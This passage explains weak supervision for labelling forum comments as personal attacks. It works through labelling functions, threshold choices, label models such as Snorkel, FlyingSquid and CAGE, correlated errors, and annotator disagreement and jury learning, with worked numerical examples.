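The Snorkel tutorial goes through the same cycle with real comments. Its writers noticed that spam often contains "check out", as in "check out my channel". A function that searched for this exact phrase covered 21.4% of the comments, one that searched for "check" alone covered 25.8%, and one that allowed other words between "check" and "out" covered 23.4%. They then read ten comments that the "check" function caught and the last one missed. Most were spam, but several were harmless, such as one from someone who was "only checking the views". They chose the last function, giving up some coverage for fewer false alarms.

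That choice did little harm because hardly anyone minds if a filter misses a few advertisements. The forum's choices affect people who have been insulted and people whose posts might be removed, so the moderators need to examine their technical settings more closely.

### Value choices in technical settings

The Snorkel tutorial advises users to "pick a reasonable threshold" for a classifier and rely on the label model to reweight its votes. Reweighting reduces the effect of a poor threshold, but it doesn't determine which threshold is reasonable, because the label model has no information about which errors do more harm.

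Changing C's cut-off for "attack" gives these results on the ten comments:

| Cut-off | Attacks flagged, out of 4 | Harmless comments flagged, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 2 | 3 |

At 0.70, C catches the remark about the new moderator. It also flags two members who are reporting abuse and one who is criticising an argument, and the rule explicitly protects all three.

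A pair of cut-offs implies a judgement about how bad each error is compared with abstaining. Let *a* be the harm of a wrong "attack" vote, *b* the harm of a wrong "no attack" vote and *c* the harm of abstaining. If *p* is the probability that a comment is an attack, an "attack" vote has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*a*, so it is better than abstaining when *p* > 1 − *c*/*a*. A "no attack" vote has an expected harm of *pb*, so it is better than abstaining when *p* < *c*/*b*. Cut-offs of 0.9 and 0.1 therefore imply that the two errors are equally bad and that each is ten times as bad as abstaining (*a* = *b* = 10*c*). Moderators who think a wrong "attack" vote is twice as bad as a wrong "no attack" vote, with *b* still at 10*c*, would need to raise the upper cut-off to 0.95.

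This calculation only works if the score is the probability that the panel would find an attack, and toxicity scores often measure something else. In Civil Comments, a widely used set of 1.8 million comments, the score is the share of raters who called a comment toxic. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* points out that a score near 0.5 reflects disagreement over values and should not be read as a 50% chance of being objectively wrong. For a classifier trained on such data, the threshold roughly sets what share of raters must object before a comment counts as toxic. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) explicitly varies that share, so the same comment can be toxic under one standard and acceptable under another.

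Some systems let the user set the strictness directly. *FlexGuard* (2026) scores text from 0 to 100 and suggests cut-offs of 20 for strict moderation, 40 for moderate and 60 for loose. If the user has a small labelled set, FlexGuard can instead try every cut-off and keep the one with the best F1. This bases the cut-off on human verdicts, but F1 gives false alarms and missed violations equal weight, so a forum that considers one worse than the other needs a different measure.

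The exact threshold may matter little when few scores lie near it. *BEAVER* (2025), which checks how likely a language model is to break a constraint, tested four thresholds from 0.4 to 0.8 on the toxicity classifier Detoxify. As the threshold rose, the number of risky prompts, out of 318, fell from 243 to 201 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 245 to 230 for Qwen2.5-14B. No model moved to a different risk band. The forum can estimate how much its choice of threshold matters by counting the archived comments that score between the thresholds it is considering.

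The writer of a labelling function also has to decide when it should abstain. C votes "no attack" when the score is low, so it clears the sarcastic remark about plastic flowers. If the moderators made it abstain on low scores instead, it would no longer clear cruel comments that are politely worded, but it would also stop casting correct "no attack" votes on comments 3, 8 and 9. The choice depends on whether the writer considers the absence of rude language good evidence that a member kept the rule.

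Exceptions have to be written in a form that a program can detect, and some members' wording will fit that form better than others'. A exempts people who write "called me" or "said I was", so a member who reports the same abuse in less predictable English may get an "attack" vote. B exempts anyone who uses quotation marks, including a member who repeats an insult for fun, so it is more lenient than the rule.

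A clause of the norm can fail to affect the training data if no function implements it. None of the three functions is written to vote "no attack" when a comment criticises an argument. The revised A abstains on "That is a stupid argument", so the label depends on other functions that look for harsh language. If those functions vote "attack" on many such comments, the final model may learn to label harsh criticism of an argument as an attack. The moderators could prevent this by making A vote "no attack" in these cases, but A would then also vote "no attack" on "That is a stupid idea, even for you."

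### Experts who do not program

The people who understand a norm best often cannot write code. *Data Programming by Demonstration* (Evensen and Choi, 2020) presents Ruler, a tool that lets them demonstrate their reasoning on examples instead. The user reads a document, highlights the words that matter, groups similar words into "concepts", links related words and picks a label. Ruler then generalises these annotations into candidate rules, and the user accepts or rejects each one.

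Suppose a user has defined a concept of items, {book, electronics}, and a concept of praise, {wonderful, great}, and marks "book" and "great" in a positive product review. Ruler can propose "book plus any praise" or "any item plus any praise". It ranks rules by multiplying the numbers of words that match each condition, so the first rule scores 1 × 2 = 2 and the second scores 2 × 2 = 4. The ranking favours broad rules because they label more data. A moderator using Ruler would have to watch for proposed rules that forbid posts the forum's own rule allows.

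Evensen and Choi compared using Ruler with writing functions in Snorkel. Ten data scientists used both tools, one to detect spam in YouTube comments and the other to judge the sentiment of Amazon reviews. The researchers varied the order and which tool went with which task. Participants had 15 minutes of instruction on each tool and 30 minutes for each task. The researchers trained a simple classifier on each person's labels and tested it on 400 examples.

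The classifiers performed about equally well. Ruler's had a slightly higher average F1 and Snorkel's a slightly higher accuracy, but neither difference was statistically significant. Participants rated Ruler easier to use (p = 0.03) and Snorkel more expressive (p = 0.05). They also rated Ruler easier to learn and more satisfying overall, but those differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10 and p = 0.12).

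The study had only ten participants, so it could have missed a real difference in performance. All ten could program in Python, which a fair comparison with Snorkel required, and they averaged 12 years of programming experience. The study suggests that Ruler saves programmers effort, but it doesn't show how well a moderator without that background would do.

Osprey (Bringer, Israeli and colleagues, 2019) divides the work of writing labelling functions between developers and experts. A developer first writes templates, such as "vote for this label if the text contains ___". Experts then fill in words or patterns in a spreadsheet and mark each as positive or negative, and Osprey generates the functions. Intel's sales group used Osprey to find tweets about customers' business deals. Only about 0.05% of the tweets that mentioned customers were relevant.

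The group's earlier system needed much more tuning. In one of its rules, "partnering" scored 0.8, "excited" up to four words earlier raised the score to 1.0, and "years ago" lowered it to 0.5. Experts spent six months adjusting such numbers. Osprey instead creates several versions of a function, for instance with different distances between two words, and the label model weights them. In a study of four tasks, three Intel product analysts took one to two weeks on average to produce a model that outperformed the older approaches. They worked in the same business group as Osprey's developers, so other experts might need more help.

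The forum could use this approach for A's eight-word limit by generating versions with limits of three, eight and fifteen words. The forum should be more careful with settings that express a value judgement, because with a label model they will be selected based on how well the functions agree. The templates also restrict what experts can state. A moderator can add insults to a spreadsheet, but cannot add the exception for quotations until a developer writes a template for it.

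Lison and colleagues' skweak is a Python toolkit that makes the developer's work easier but still requires code. It has ready-made parts for word lists, neighbouring words and whole documents, and its functions can vote that an example does *not* belong to a category without choosing another. With only two labels, voting against "attack" is the same as voting "no attack". Such votes would become useful if the forum separated insults, threats and spam, since a function could then rule out spam and leave the rest open. Argilla's *Weak Supervision* guide describes a similar division of labour, in which users define simple rules on a screen and developers add Python functions.

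Other tools require even less of the expert. Zhang and colleagues describe systems that propose a rule, leaving the expert to judge only whether it is better than guessing, and language models can now draft functions from a plain description. In each case the expert relies on a description of what the code does, and the description can be wrong. *Data Labeling using Weak Supervision* (2020), a blog tutorial on toxic comments, includes a function that is meant to vote "non-toxic" when a comment mentions at least three entities of certain types, such as people, places or laws. The code counts entities of every type, including dates and sums of money, because it measures the length of a list of yes-or-no answers instead of counting the yeses. Moderators who cannot read code can still catch such a mistake by writing down how each function should vote on a few dozen comments and comparing that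 with its actual votes.

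## Combining conflicting votes into one label

Once the functions have voted, the moderators need a single label for each comment. The simplest method is majority vote, but it often produces ties when there are only a few functions. With the repaired version of A, four of the ten development comments have more than one vote, and three of those are ties. A and B conflict on comment 2, and B and C conflict on comments 5 and 8.

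Majority vote also treats every function as equally reliable. Suppose a new comment reads "You muppet, that rose is called 'Clown'." A votes "attack" because its insult list includes "muppet". B votes "no attack" because the only word in the comment from its own list, "Clown", is inside quotation marks. C votes "no attack" because the toxicity score is low. Majority vote labels the comment "no attack" by two votes to one. If A is usually right and the others are often wrong, the case is much closer than two to one.

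In an older method, a developer ranks the functions in a chain of if-then statements, and each example takes the first label the chain produces. Ratner and colleagues had three text-extraction systems of this type, which often took experts weeks or more to tune. When they gave the same functions to a label model instead, F1 rose in all six comparisons, by 0.5 to 4.9 points.

Weighting the votes helps most when a few functions vote on each example and disagree. In a 2019 paper on Snorkel, Ratner and colleagues showed that weights can change little when most examples have only one vote. They also change little when each example has a great many votes from functions that are right more than half the time, because the majority is then nearly always correct. In a project on chest X-rays, with 2.3 votes per example, weighting raised label accuracy by 7.0 points over majority vote. In two other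 projects, each with 1.2 votes per example, weighting added 2.8 points in one and 0.1 in the other. The forum's functions cast 1.3 votes per comment on the development set, so the moderators can't tell from that number alone how much they would gain.

Weighting may matter more when one class is rare, as attacks probably are on the forum. In *Fast and Three-rious*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) compared models trained on majority-vote labels with models trained on labels from their own label model, FlyingSquid, across seven tasks. FlyingSquid raised F1 by 0.5 to 4.0 points in the four tasks where 32% to 53% of the examples were positive, and by about 30 to 34 points in the three where only 3% to 12% were. Some of that gain may arise because FlyingSquid, unlike majority vote, takes class balance into account.

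### Weighing each vote by its accuracy

The simplest label model is the independent-vote model, which Ratner and colleagues set out in 2016. Each function has a fixed chance of voting and, when it votes, a fixed chance of being right. The functions err independently given the true label, so on comments that really are attacks, B is no more likely to be wrong when A is wrong.

Suppose A is right 90% of the time, B 80% and C 70%. If the muppet comment is an attack, A is right and the other two are wrong, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054. If it is harmless, A is wrong and the other two are right, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056. If half of all comments are attacks, the probability that this one is an attack is 0.054 / (0.054 + 0.056), or about 0.49.

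If only one comment in ten is an attack, the moderators multiply the first product by 0.1 and the second by 0.9. The probability that the comment is an attack falls to about 0.10.

The same calculation becomes a sum when written in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "attack" divided by the probability of "no attack". If *s* is the share of comments that are attacks, the log-odds start at log(*s* / (1 − *s*)). Each "attack" vote adds log(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)), and each "no attack" vote subtracts it. With natural logarithms, A's vote has a weight of 2.20, B's 1.39 and C's 0.85. A function that is right half the time has a weight of zero, and one that is right 99% of the time has a weight of 4.60.

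For the muppet comment, the votes sum to 2.20 − 1.39 − 0.85 = −0.04, which means the chance that it is an attack is almost even. If only one comment in ten is an attack, the class balance subtracts another 2.20, as much as a "no attack" vote from a function with 90% accuracy.

An abstention doesn't affect a comment's soft label, because under the model a function is equally likely to abstain on attacks and on harmless comments. If every function abstains, the soft label is therefore the class balance.

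The table applies these weights to seven of the development comments, using the repaired A.

| Comment | Votes | Majority | Soft label, half are attacks | Soft label, one in ten | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "You are an idiot if you prune roses in July." | A, B, C: attack | attack | 0.99 | 0.90 | attack |
| 2. "He called me an idiot…" | A: no attack; B: attack | tie | 0.31 | 0.05 | no attack |
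| 4. "Did your parents do your thinking for you too?" | none | none | 0.50 | 0.10 | attack |
| 5. "She wrote 'you clueless troll'…" | B: no attack; C: attack | tie | 0.37 | 0.06 | no attack |
| 7. "The new moderator is a clown." | B: attack | attack | 0.80 | 0.31 | attack |
| 8. "My neighbour works as a clown…" | B: attack; C: no attack | tie | 0.63 | 0.16 | no attack |
| 10. "…Perhaps plastic flowers would suit you." | C: no attack | no attack | 0.30 | 0.05 | attack |

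The weights break all three ties. They break two correctly if half of all comments are attacks, and all three if one in ten is. But the one-in-ten class balance also lowers the attack probability of comment 7, which is a real attack, to below 0.5. No choice of weights can correct the label for comment 10, because only C votes on it and C is wrong.

Soft labels can help even when weighting rarely changes which label wins. In the Snorkel project where weighting made the labels only 0.1 points more accurate, a final model trained on the weighted labels scored 5.5 F1 points higher than one trained on an unweighted average of the votes. Ratner and colleagues found some improvement in all six of their projects, though only half a point in one.

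### Finding the accuracies without true labels

The moderators could measure each function's accuracy on the gold set, but a small gold set may contain only a few votes from a function that usually abstains. Label models instead estimate accuracy from how often the functions agree across the whole archive. In 2016, Ratner and colleagues searched for the accuracies that made the observed votes most probable. Fu and colleagues replaced the search with a formula that takes three functions at a time, which made fitting 170 times faster on average. They note that a 2013 paper on crowd workers by Manas Joglekar and colleagues used an equivalent method for voters who never abstain.

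The derivation uses only averages. An "attack" vote counts as +1 and a "no attack" vote as −1, and the true label is coded the same way. A vote multiplied by the true label is then +1 when the vote is right and −1 when it is wrong. The average of that product, *a*, equals 2 × accuracy − 1, so it is 0 for a function that guesses at random and 1 for one that is always right.

Nobody can observe *a* directly, because nobody has the true labels. But the moderators can multiply the votes of two functions together. The result is +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree, and its average, *m*, equals 2 × agreement − 1. Multiplying both votes by the true label leaves their product unchanged, because the true label squared is always 1. If the functions err independently, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

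*m*₁₂ = *a*₁ × *a*₂

One such equation has two unknowns. A third function supplies two more equations and only one more unknown, so the moderators can solve for all three:

*a*₁ = √(*m*₁₂ × *m*₁₃ / *m*₂₃)

Suppose the moderators collect the archived comments on which A, B and C all voted and count how often each pair agreed.

| Pair | Agreement | *m* |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 74% | 0.48 |
| A and C | 66% | 0.32 |
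| B and C | 62% | 0.24 |

For A, the formula gives √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = √0.64 = 0.8, so A is right 90% of the time. Swapping the roles of the functions gives 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C, or accuracies of 80% and 70%. A gets the highest estimate because it agrees with each of the others more than they agree with each other.

These estimates depend on measured agreement rates, and if all three functions voted on 600 comments, chance alone could easily move a rate by two percentage points. If B and C had agreed on 60% of the comments instead of 62%, A's estimated accuracy would have been 94%. Fu and colleagues proved that the error shrinks with the square root of the number of unlabelled examples, so four times as many comments halve it. Their bound on the error also grows steeply as the weakest function gets closer to random guessing. Lowering that function's accuracy from 70% to 60% makes the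 bound 32 times as large, although the actual error may grow much less.

With more than three labelling functions, each belongs to several groups of three, and each group produces a slightly different estimate of the function's accuracy. FlyingSquid takes the mean or median of these estimates. Using one arbitrary group per function instead lowered performance by 23.8 points on average.

Most functions abstain often, so a forum may have few comments on which all three vote. FlyingSquid in effect counts an abstention as 0 when it averages the products. It therefore recovers coverage × (2 × accuracy − 1), and uses the known coverage to calculate the accuracy. If A votes on 20% of comments and is right on 90% of those, the recovered value is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Dividing by the coverage gives 0.8 again.

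### Four assumptions behind the estimate

The formula depends on the functions being better than chance on average. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement as 90%, 80% and 70%, because functions that are usually wrong agree with one another just as often. FlyingSquid chooses between the two solutions by assuming that the values of *a* sum to zero or more. If the moderators' functions were mostly wrong, it would return inverted labels without warning.

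The formula also assumes that errors are independent. The moderators can sometimes tell that this assumption has failed because the result is impossible. For example, if B and C had agreed on only 55% of the comments, the formula would have given A an accuracy of 112%. But dependent errors can also produce believable numbers that are badly wrong.

The class balance doesn't affect these accuracy estimates, but it strongly affects the soft labels. If attacks were as rare as the hateful tweets in Tonneau and colleagues' sample (0.29%), even three "attack" votes would give a soft label of only about 0.20. The forum can take the class balance from the random part of its gold set, and Fu and colleagues point to methods that estimate it from the votes.

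That figure is probably too low, because functions do not abstain at random. A votes only when it finds an insult, and attacks are far more common among comments with insults than in the archive as a whole. The model still applies the archive's class balance to these comments. The moderators could correct for this by estimating the share of attacks separately among comments on which A votes, if the gold set contains enough of them.

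Finally, the formula assumes that each function is equally accurate on attacks and on harmless comments, which doesn't fit C well. On the development set, C was right about three of the four harmless comments it voted on, but only one of the two attacks. If those rates held across the archive, C would vote "no attack" on half of the attacks and three quarters of the harmless comments. That vote would be weak evidence, and should multiply the odds of an attack by 0.5 / 0.75, or about 0.67. A function that was right 70% of the time on both classes would multiply them by 0.43, so the simple model would give too much weight to C's "no attack" votes on polite cruelty. Fu and colleagues describe a longer version of the three-function method that estimates the two accuracies separately, but it requires a known class balance.

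### Functions that make the same mistakes

Suppose a moderator adds a copy of C under a different name. The copy adds no new information, but the independent-vote model treats its vote as independent evidence. The muppet comment now has three "no attack" votes against one, and its soft label drops from 0.49 to about 0.29 even if the estimated accuracies stay the same.

They will change, because the model estimates accuracy from agreement. C and its copy always agree, so applying the three-function formula to A, C and the copy gives C an accuracy of 100% and A an accuracy of 66%. Ratner and colleagues describe an even worse case with ten functions. Five always vote alike and are right half the time, while the other five err independently and are right 99% of the time. The independent-vote model gives the first five an accuracy of 100% and the other five an accuracy of 50%.

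Partial dependence is more common and harder to notice. Suppose B and C are still right 80% and 70% of the time, but are both wrong on 12% of comments instead of the 6% that independence would give. They now agree on 74% of comments. The formula estimates A's accuracy at 78% instead of 90%, B's at 92% instead of 80%, and C's at 78% instead of 70%. If the classes are even, the muppet comment then gets a soft label of 0.08. The correct value is about 0.64, because B and C are often wrong together, so their agreement is weak evidence.

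The forum's functions share weaknesses. "You would be an idiot not to enter those dahlias" contains an insult near "you" and a word from B's list, and the classifier in C may react to the same word. If all three vote "attack" and the classes are equally common, the soft label is 0.99, even though the comment is a compliment. Language-model graders may also share mistakes if they learned from similar data.

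A label model can allow for dependence by including it as another explanation for agreement. In Snorkel, a pair of related functions gets an extra weight that applies whenever the two vote alike. The model can then attribute some of their agreement to the relationship and doesn't have to credit all of it to accuracy. Ratner and colleagues let users declare four types of relationship:

- Similar functions are near-duplicates, such as versions of A that search for an insult within three, eight or fifteen words of "you".
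- A fixing function votes only where another function has voted, and corrects its mistakes. The forum's original reported-speech function was meant to do this for the insult function.
- A reinforcing function also votes only where another has voted, but confirms its correct votes.
- Exclusive functions rarely or never vote on the same example.

In a project to find mentions of diseases, declaring such relationships between functions raised F1 by 2.3 points. But users often struggle to list them, and the list changes whenever someone edits a function. Snorkel can instead search the votes for related pairs of functions. With 100 functions and 10,000 examples, Ratner and colleagues found that this search took 15 seconds, while fitting a model with every possible pair took about 45 minutes.

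They tested it on 125 functions that participants in a user study had written to find married couples in news articles. Many of the functions were likely to overlap. A label model that accounted for dependence between functions reached an F1 of 56.6, compared with 50.0 for the best participant's functions alone. On the task about chemicals and diseases, the improvement was only 0.7 points, and modelling too many relationships made the results worse. Zhang and colleagues report that other methods inspect the functions' source code for relationships.

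FlyingSquid instead has the user mark which functions are related, and forms groups of three only from functions that are independent of one another. If the forum marks B and C as related, no valid group is left. Fu and colleagues offer a fallback that divides a function's average vote by the average true label, which the class balance determines. If one comment in ten is an attack, the average true label is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. If A always votes, and votes "attack" on 18% of comments, its average vote is −0.64, and −0.64 / −0.8 gives the same 0.8 as before. The fallback fails when the two classes are equally common, because it then divides by zero.

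For a forum with only a few functions, the easiest protection is to read the functions' mistakes on the development set and note which functions get the same examples wrong. The moderators can then merge near-duplicates into one function before fitting any model.

### Letting experts state how accurate a function should be

So far the moderators have had no direct say over the weights, which is a problem for functions that encode exceptions. For example, a function that recognises when members are reporting abuse can lose weight for contradicting many functions that search for rude words, even when it is right.

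In *Data Programming using Continuous and Quality-Guided Labeling Functions* (2019), Chatterjee, Ramakrishnan and Sarawagi present CAGE, a label model that accepts the user's guess of what fraction of each labelling function's votes are correct. CAGE fits the votes while trying to keep each function's accuracy close to that guess.

The researchers added the guesses because fitting the votes alone can fail. If every function votes only when it is right, swapping the labels' meanings fits the votes equally well, so accuracy can be 100% or 0% depending on where the search starts. A good starting point doesn't always help. If some "no attack" functions vote on every comment, the "attack" functions vote only on real attacks, and attacks are rare, the search can drift to a solution that treats both groups' votes as evidence for the same label.

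CAGE scores a possible solution by adding two parts. One measures how probable the solution makes the observed votes. The other adds, for each function,

*q* log *r* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *r*)

where *q* is the user's guess and *r* is the accuracy that the solution implies for that function's votes. This expression is highest when *r* equals *q*. With a guess of 90%, a solution that implies 80% loses only 0.04, while one that implies 10% loses 1.76. The guess therefore does much more to prevent an inverted answer than to separate a good function from a slightly better one.

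The guesses also influence the result but don't determine it. In the formula as written, the part that measures fit grows with the number of comments and the part that contains the guesses doesn't, so in a large archive the votes can outweigh a guess they clearly contradict. A guess matters most when several solutions fit about equally well.

Chatterjee and colleagues compared versions of CAGE with Snorkel and majority vote. These are the F1 scores of the combined labels on the five datasets where all the versions could run.

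| Dataset | Majority vote | Snorkel | CAGE without guesses or scores | CAGE with guesses | CAGE with guesses and scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married couples | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Chemicals and diseases | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Text-message spam | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Radar signals | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Iris flowers | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

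The guesses raised F1 by 0.11 on spam, by 0.01 or 0.02 on two other datasets, and not at all on the remaining two. Their clearer benefit was to keep scores stable during training. Without them, scores swung unpredictably on all three datasets that the researchers plotted, so a user without labelled examples would not know when to stop training. Two simpler ways of using the guesses did not improve results on any of the four datasets where the researchers tried them.

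CAGE also beat Snorkel on three datasets without any guesses. CAGE gives each function a separate parameter for each class, so a function can vote often on attacks and rarely on harmless comments. In the version of Snorkel's model that Chatterjee and colleagues describe, the two voting rates have to add up to 100%, so a function that voted on 30% of attacks would have to vote on 70% of harmless comments.

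The rest of the improvement came from functions that return a score instead of a fixed vote. The forum's C could return the classifier's score, so the moderators would not need to choose the 0.9 cut-off. They would still have to make a judgement about the classifier by stating the average score they expect when C is right, but this is less abrupt than a cut-off.

These experiments provide little evidence about how much an expert's detailed knowledge helps. The researchers gave every function the same default guess of 90%, whatever its true accuracy, and a default of 80% worked equally well. In another test, they added random errors to accuracies measured on labelled examples. On the dataset about married couples, the measured accuracies without added errors gave the best results, but even large errors did little harm. This is reassuring for moderators who can only guess roughly. But it also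 suggests that changing a guess from 80% to 95% may barely change the labels, so moderators who want a function to have more influence should check that it does.

In the independent-vote model, they can set a weight directly. If they set A's accuracy to 95% instead of 90%, the muppet comment's score rises from 0.49 to 0.67 with even classes. The accuracy they enter should be how often they expect A to match the panel, which they can test on the gold set. It shouldn't express how important they think A's part of the rule is, because an exaggerated accuracy produces labels that are too confident.

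A weight also cannot fully express an exception. The forum's rule allows quoting an attack to report it, however rude the quoted words are. In a weighted vote, enough "attack" votes can always outweigh that exception. If A, B and C all voted "attack", a separate function for reported abuse would need an accuracy of 98.8% to bring the soft label down to 0.5, assuming both classes are equally common. The moderators can get closer to the rule by building the exception into each function, as they did for A and B, or by letting the reported-abuse function decide the label before the others vote. The second option brings back a small part of the old ranked chain, and no other vote can correct the function when it mistakes mockery for a report.

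## When functions disagree about values or fail some groups

Functions can disagree because one of them is wrong or because their writers have different views about what members may say. The label model treats both kinds of disagreement as error, so it can learn a standard that the forum never adopted.

### How agreement can replace the rule

Suppose the moderators replace B and C with two functions that react to swearing. Function D votes "attack" when a comment contains a word from a list of swear words, and function E does so when a profanity classifier gives the comment a high score. Otherwise, each votes "no attack". Suppose also that the moderators have improved A so that it votes on every comment and always follows the rule.

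D and E agree with each other on 95% of comments, and each agrees with A on 60%. The values of *m* are therefore 0.90 for D and E and 0.20 for each pair that includes A. The three-function estimate gives:

- For A, √(0.20 × 0.20 / 0.90) = 0.21, or an accuracy of 61%.
- For D and E, √(0.20 × 0.90 / 0.20) = 0.95, or an accuracy of 97%.

In fact, A is right every time, and D and E are each right 60% of the time. If half of all comments are attacks, "These bloody slugs ate every hosta I own" gets a soft label of 0.999 for "attack", because D and E outweigh A. "You are an idiot if you prune roses in July" contains no swear word and gets 0.001.

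D and E are wrong together on 37.5% of comments, and the combined label is wrong on all of those comments. Using A alone would have produced no errors. The moderators cannot see this from the output, since 61% and 97% are both believable accuracies. A larger archive would not help, because it would only make the same two estimates more precise.

The standard label model explains why this happens. Shin, Cromp and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Source Bias for Fairer Weak Supervision*, write it as

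*P*(λ₁, …, λₘ, *y*) = (1/*Z*) exp(θ*ᵧ* *y* + Σ θ*ⱼ* λ*ⱼ* *y*)

Here *y* is the hidden label, coded as +1 or −1, and λ*ⱼ* is the vote of function *j*. The number θ*ⱼ* is larger for more accurate functions, θ*ᵧ* sets the class balance, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula contains neither the forum's rule nor the panel's verdicts. In practice, *y* is whatever the functions agree about, which in this example is mostly swearing.

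The outcome therefore depends on how many functions each side writes. If the moderators replaced E with a near-copy of A that matched A on 95% of comments, the same formula would put A's accuracy at 97% and D's at 61%. A moderator who dislikes swearing could change the forum's standard by writing one extra function, without having to persuade anyone.

Even if D and E were declared related, they would still conflict on 40% of comments. The votes alone can't show which one matches the rule, so only the panel can settle it. Salimi, Howe and Suciu (2019) raised a similar objection to systems such as Snorkel in *Data Management for Causal Algorithmic Fairness*. They argued that a method that judges sources by their conflicts cannot capture fairness, and called for ways to detect biased sources and combine their votes fairly.

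Majority vote has the same weakness. In *STRIVE* (2026), which tests language models as judges of plausibility, five weaker judges voting together got 33% of a set of items right, while the best of the five alone got 47%.

### Error, unclear rules and rival values

A conflict between functions can have three causes, and each needs a different remedy.

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error | D votes "attack" on "Bloody hell, what a dahlia!" Even D's writer agrees that the comment attacks nobody. | Repair the function |
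| Unclear norm | One function votes "attack" on "People who garden with peat are vandals" and another votes "no attack". The rule mentions "a person" but not groups. | Amend the norm |
| Rival values | One moderator wants no swearing at all, and another thinks that swearing at slugs is harmless. | Decide openly whose standard applies |

The votes look the same in all three cases, so the moderators have to read the comments. They can sample comments on which the functions conflict and ask the panellists to judge each one independently. If the panel is unanimous, the function that disagrees with it is probably wrong.

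If the panel is split, each panellist can point to the words of the rule they relied on. Sometimes they have read the same words differently, and clearer wording will settle the matter. If they understand each other's readings and still want different outcomes, better wording can't remove the disagreement, so someone with authority has to choose a standard, and the forum should publish the choice. Amending an unclear rule can also involve a choice of values, since the forum has to decide whether groups deserve the same protection as individuals.

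The current rule forbids attacks on people but does not forbid swearing, so a moderator who wants to ban swearing should propose a new rule. Until the forum adopts one, D's votes should count only as far as swearing helps to predict attacks.

### Why people disagree about offensive language

D applies a standard that some people hold. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 people in the United States how offensive they found 15 posts. In five of the posts, the writer swore without referring to any group, for example about mosquito bites. People who valued tradition found these posts more offensive (a correlation of 0.25), as did conservatives (0.17) and people who believed there is a correct way to use English (0.11).

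These correlations are modest, with the largest accounting for only about 6% of the variation in ratings. The link was much stronger for posts that expressed prejudice against Black people. Participants who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found those posts less offensive, with a correlation of −0.51. Differences by race were smaller. Black participants gave an average rating of 3.85 out of 5, and white participants gave 3.59.

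In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters per post. Conservative participants rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist than liberal participants did. The majority label for such a post therefore depends partly on whom the researchers recruit.

Sap and colleagues asked for personal opinions, so their results do not show how much people would differ when applying a written rule. Detailed guidelines can reduce the differences, as Röttger and colleagues found, but some usually remain. Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, cite a study in which agreement remained low (0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect) after annotators had read Twitter's definition of hateful conduct. Another study they cite found a Fleiss' κ of only 0.46 between expert moderators. In their own study, 170 people judged one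 hateful and one harmless post, and their judgements varied with age and personality, though two posts are too few to show how general that pattern is.

A ready-made classifier can bring some of these opinions into the forum's labels. Sap and colleagues tested Perspective API, a widely used commercial toxicity classifier, on the 571 posts. For the anti-Black posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people low in them, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). For posts in African American English, its scores matched the ratings of people with strict views about correct English significantly better than those of other people. Sap and colleagues describe this as a pilot study, but it gives the forum reason to check whose opinions function C reproduces.

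### Keeping several standpoints apart

A team can keep people's opinions separate, instead of merging them before training, and decide later whose should count. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built such a system in *Jury Learning*. It learned from 107,620 social media comments. Five people from a pool of 17,280 had rated each comment for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 4. The data also included the raters' gender, race, politics and other characteristics.

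The system learns to predict how each annotator would rate a new comment. Its operator then describes a jury, for example twelve people of whom six are women and four are Black. The system draws annotators who fit the description, predicts their ratings and averages them. It does this 100 times and returns the median result. The operator can also ask for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the decision.

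These predictions were closer to individual opinions than those of a conventional classifier, which gives everyone the same answer.

| Average error on the 0–4 scale | Conventional classifier | Jury learning |
|---|---|---|
| All annotators | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Asian annotators | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Black annotators | 1.12 | 0.65 |

A version given each annotator's groups but not their individual history had an error of 0.81, so most of the improvement came from learning about individuals. This fits the modest correlations Sap and colleagues found for many group traits. A forum that reserved seats by group and assumed each group's members think alike would lose most of this benefit.

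Gordon and colleagues also asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries, and analysed the choices of 16 of them. The share of non-white members in these juries was 2.9 times that in the original pool of annotators. On average, the juries changed 13.6% of the conventional classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that had divided annotators more than usual. This shows that the choice of jury affects decisions, but not that the new decisions were better.

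The method has several costs:

- It needs a record of each annotator's labels and personal characteristics, which could leak.
- An operator can choose a biased jury, whether by accident or on purpose.
- A company can blame the jury for decisions that remain the company's responsibility.
- The jury still returns one verdict, so members of the minority still lose, although the operator can see who they are.

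Predictions of individual ratings are also less reliable for people with unusual opinions. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 prediction algorithms on 46 datasets and found larger errors for annotators who often disagreed with others. Having fewer ratings from an annotator made no significant difference. The models are therefore least accurate for the people whom a majority vote overrules most often.

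A later model, presented in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025), performed at least as well as jury learning and trained about twice as fast. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) extends jury learning to chatbots. It fits a reward model for each annotator, built from a small set of shared components, and then forms a jury from these models.

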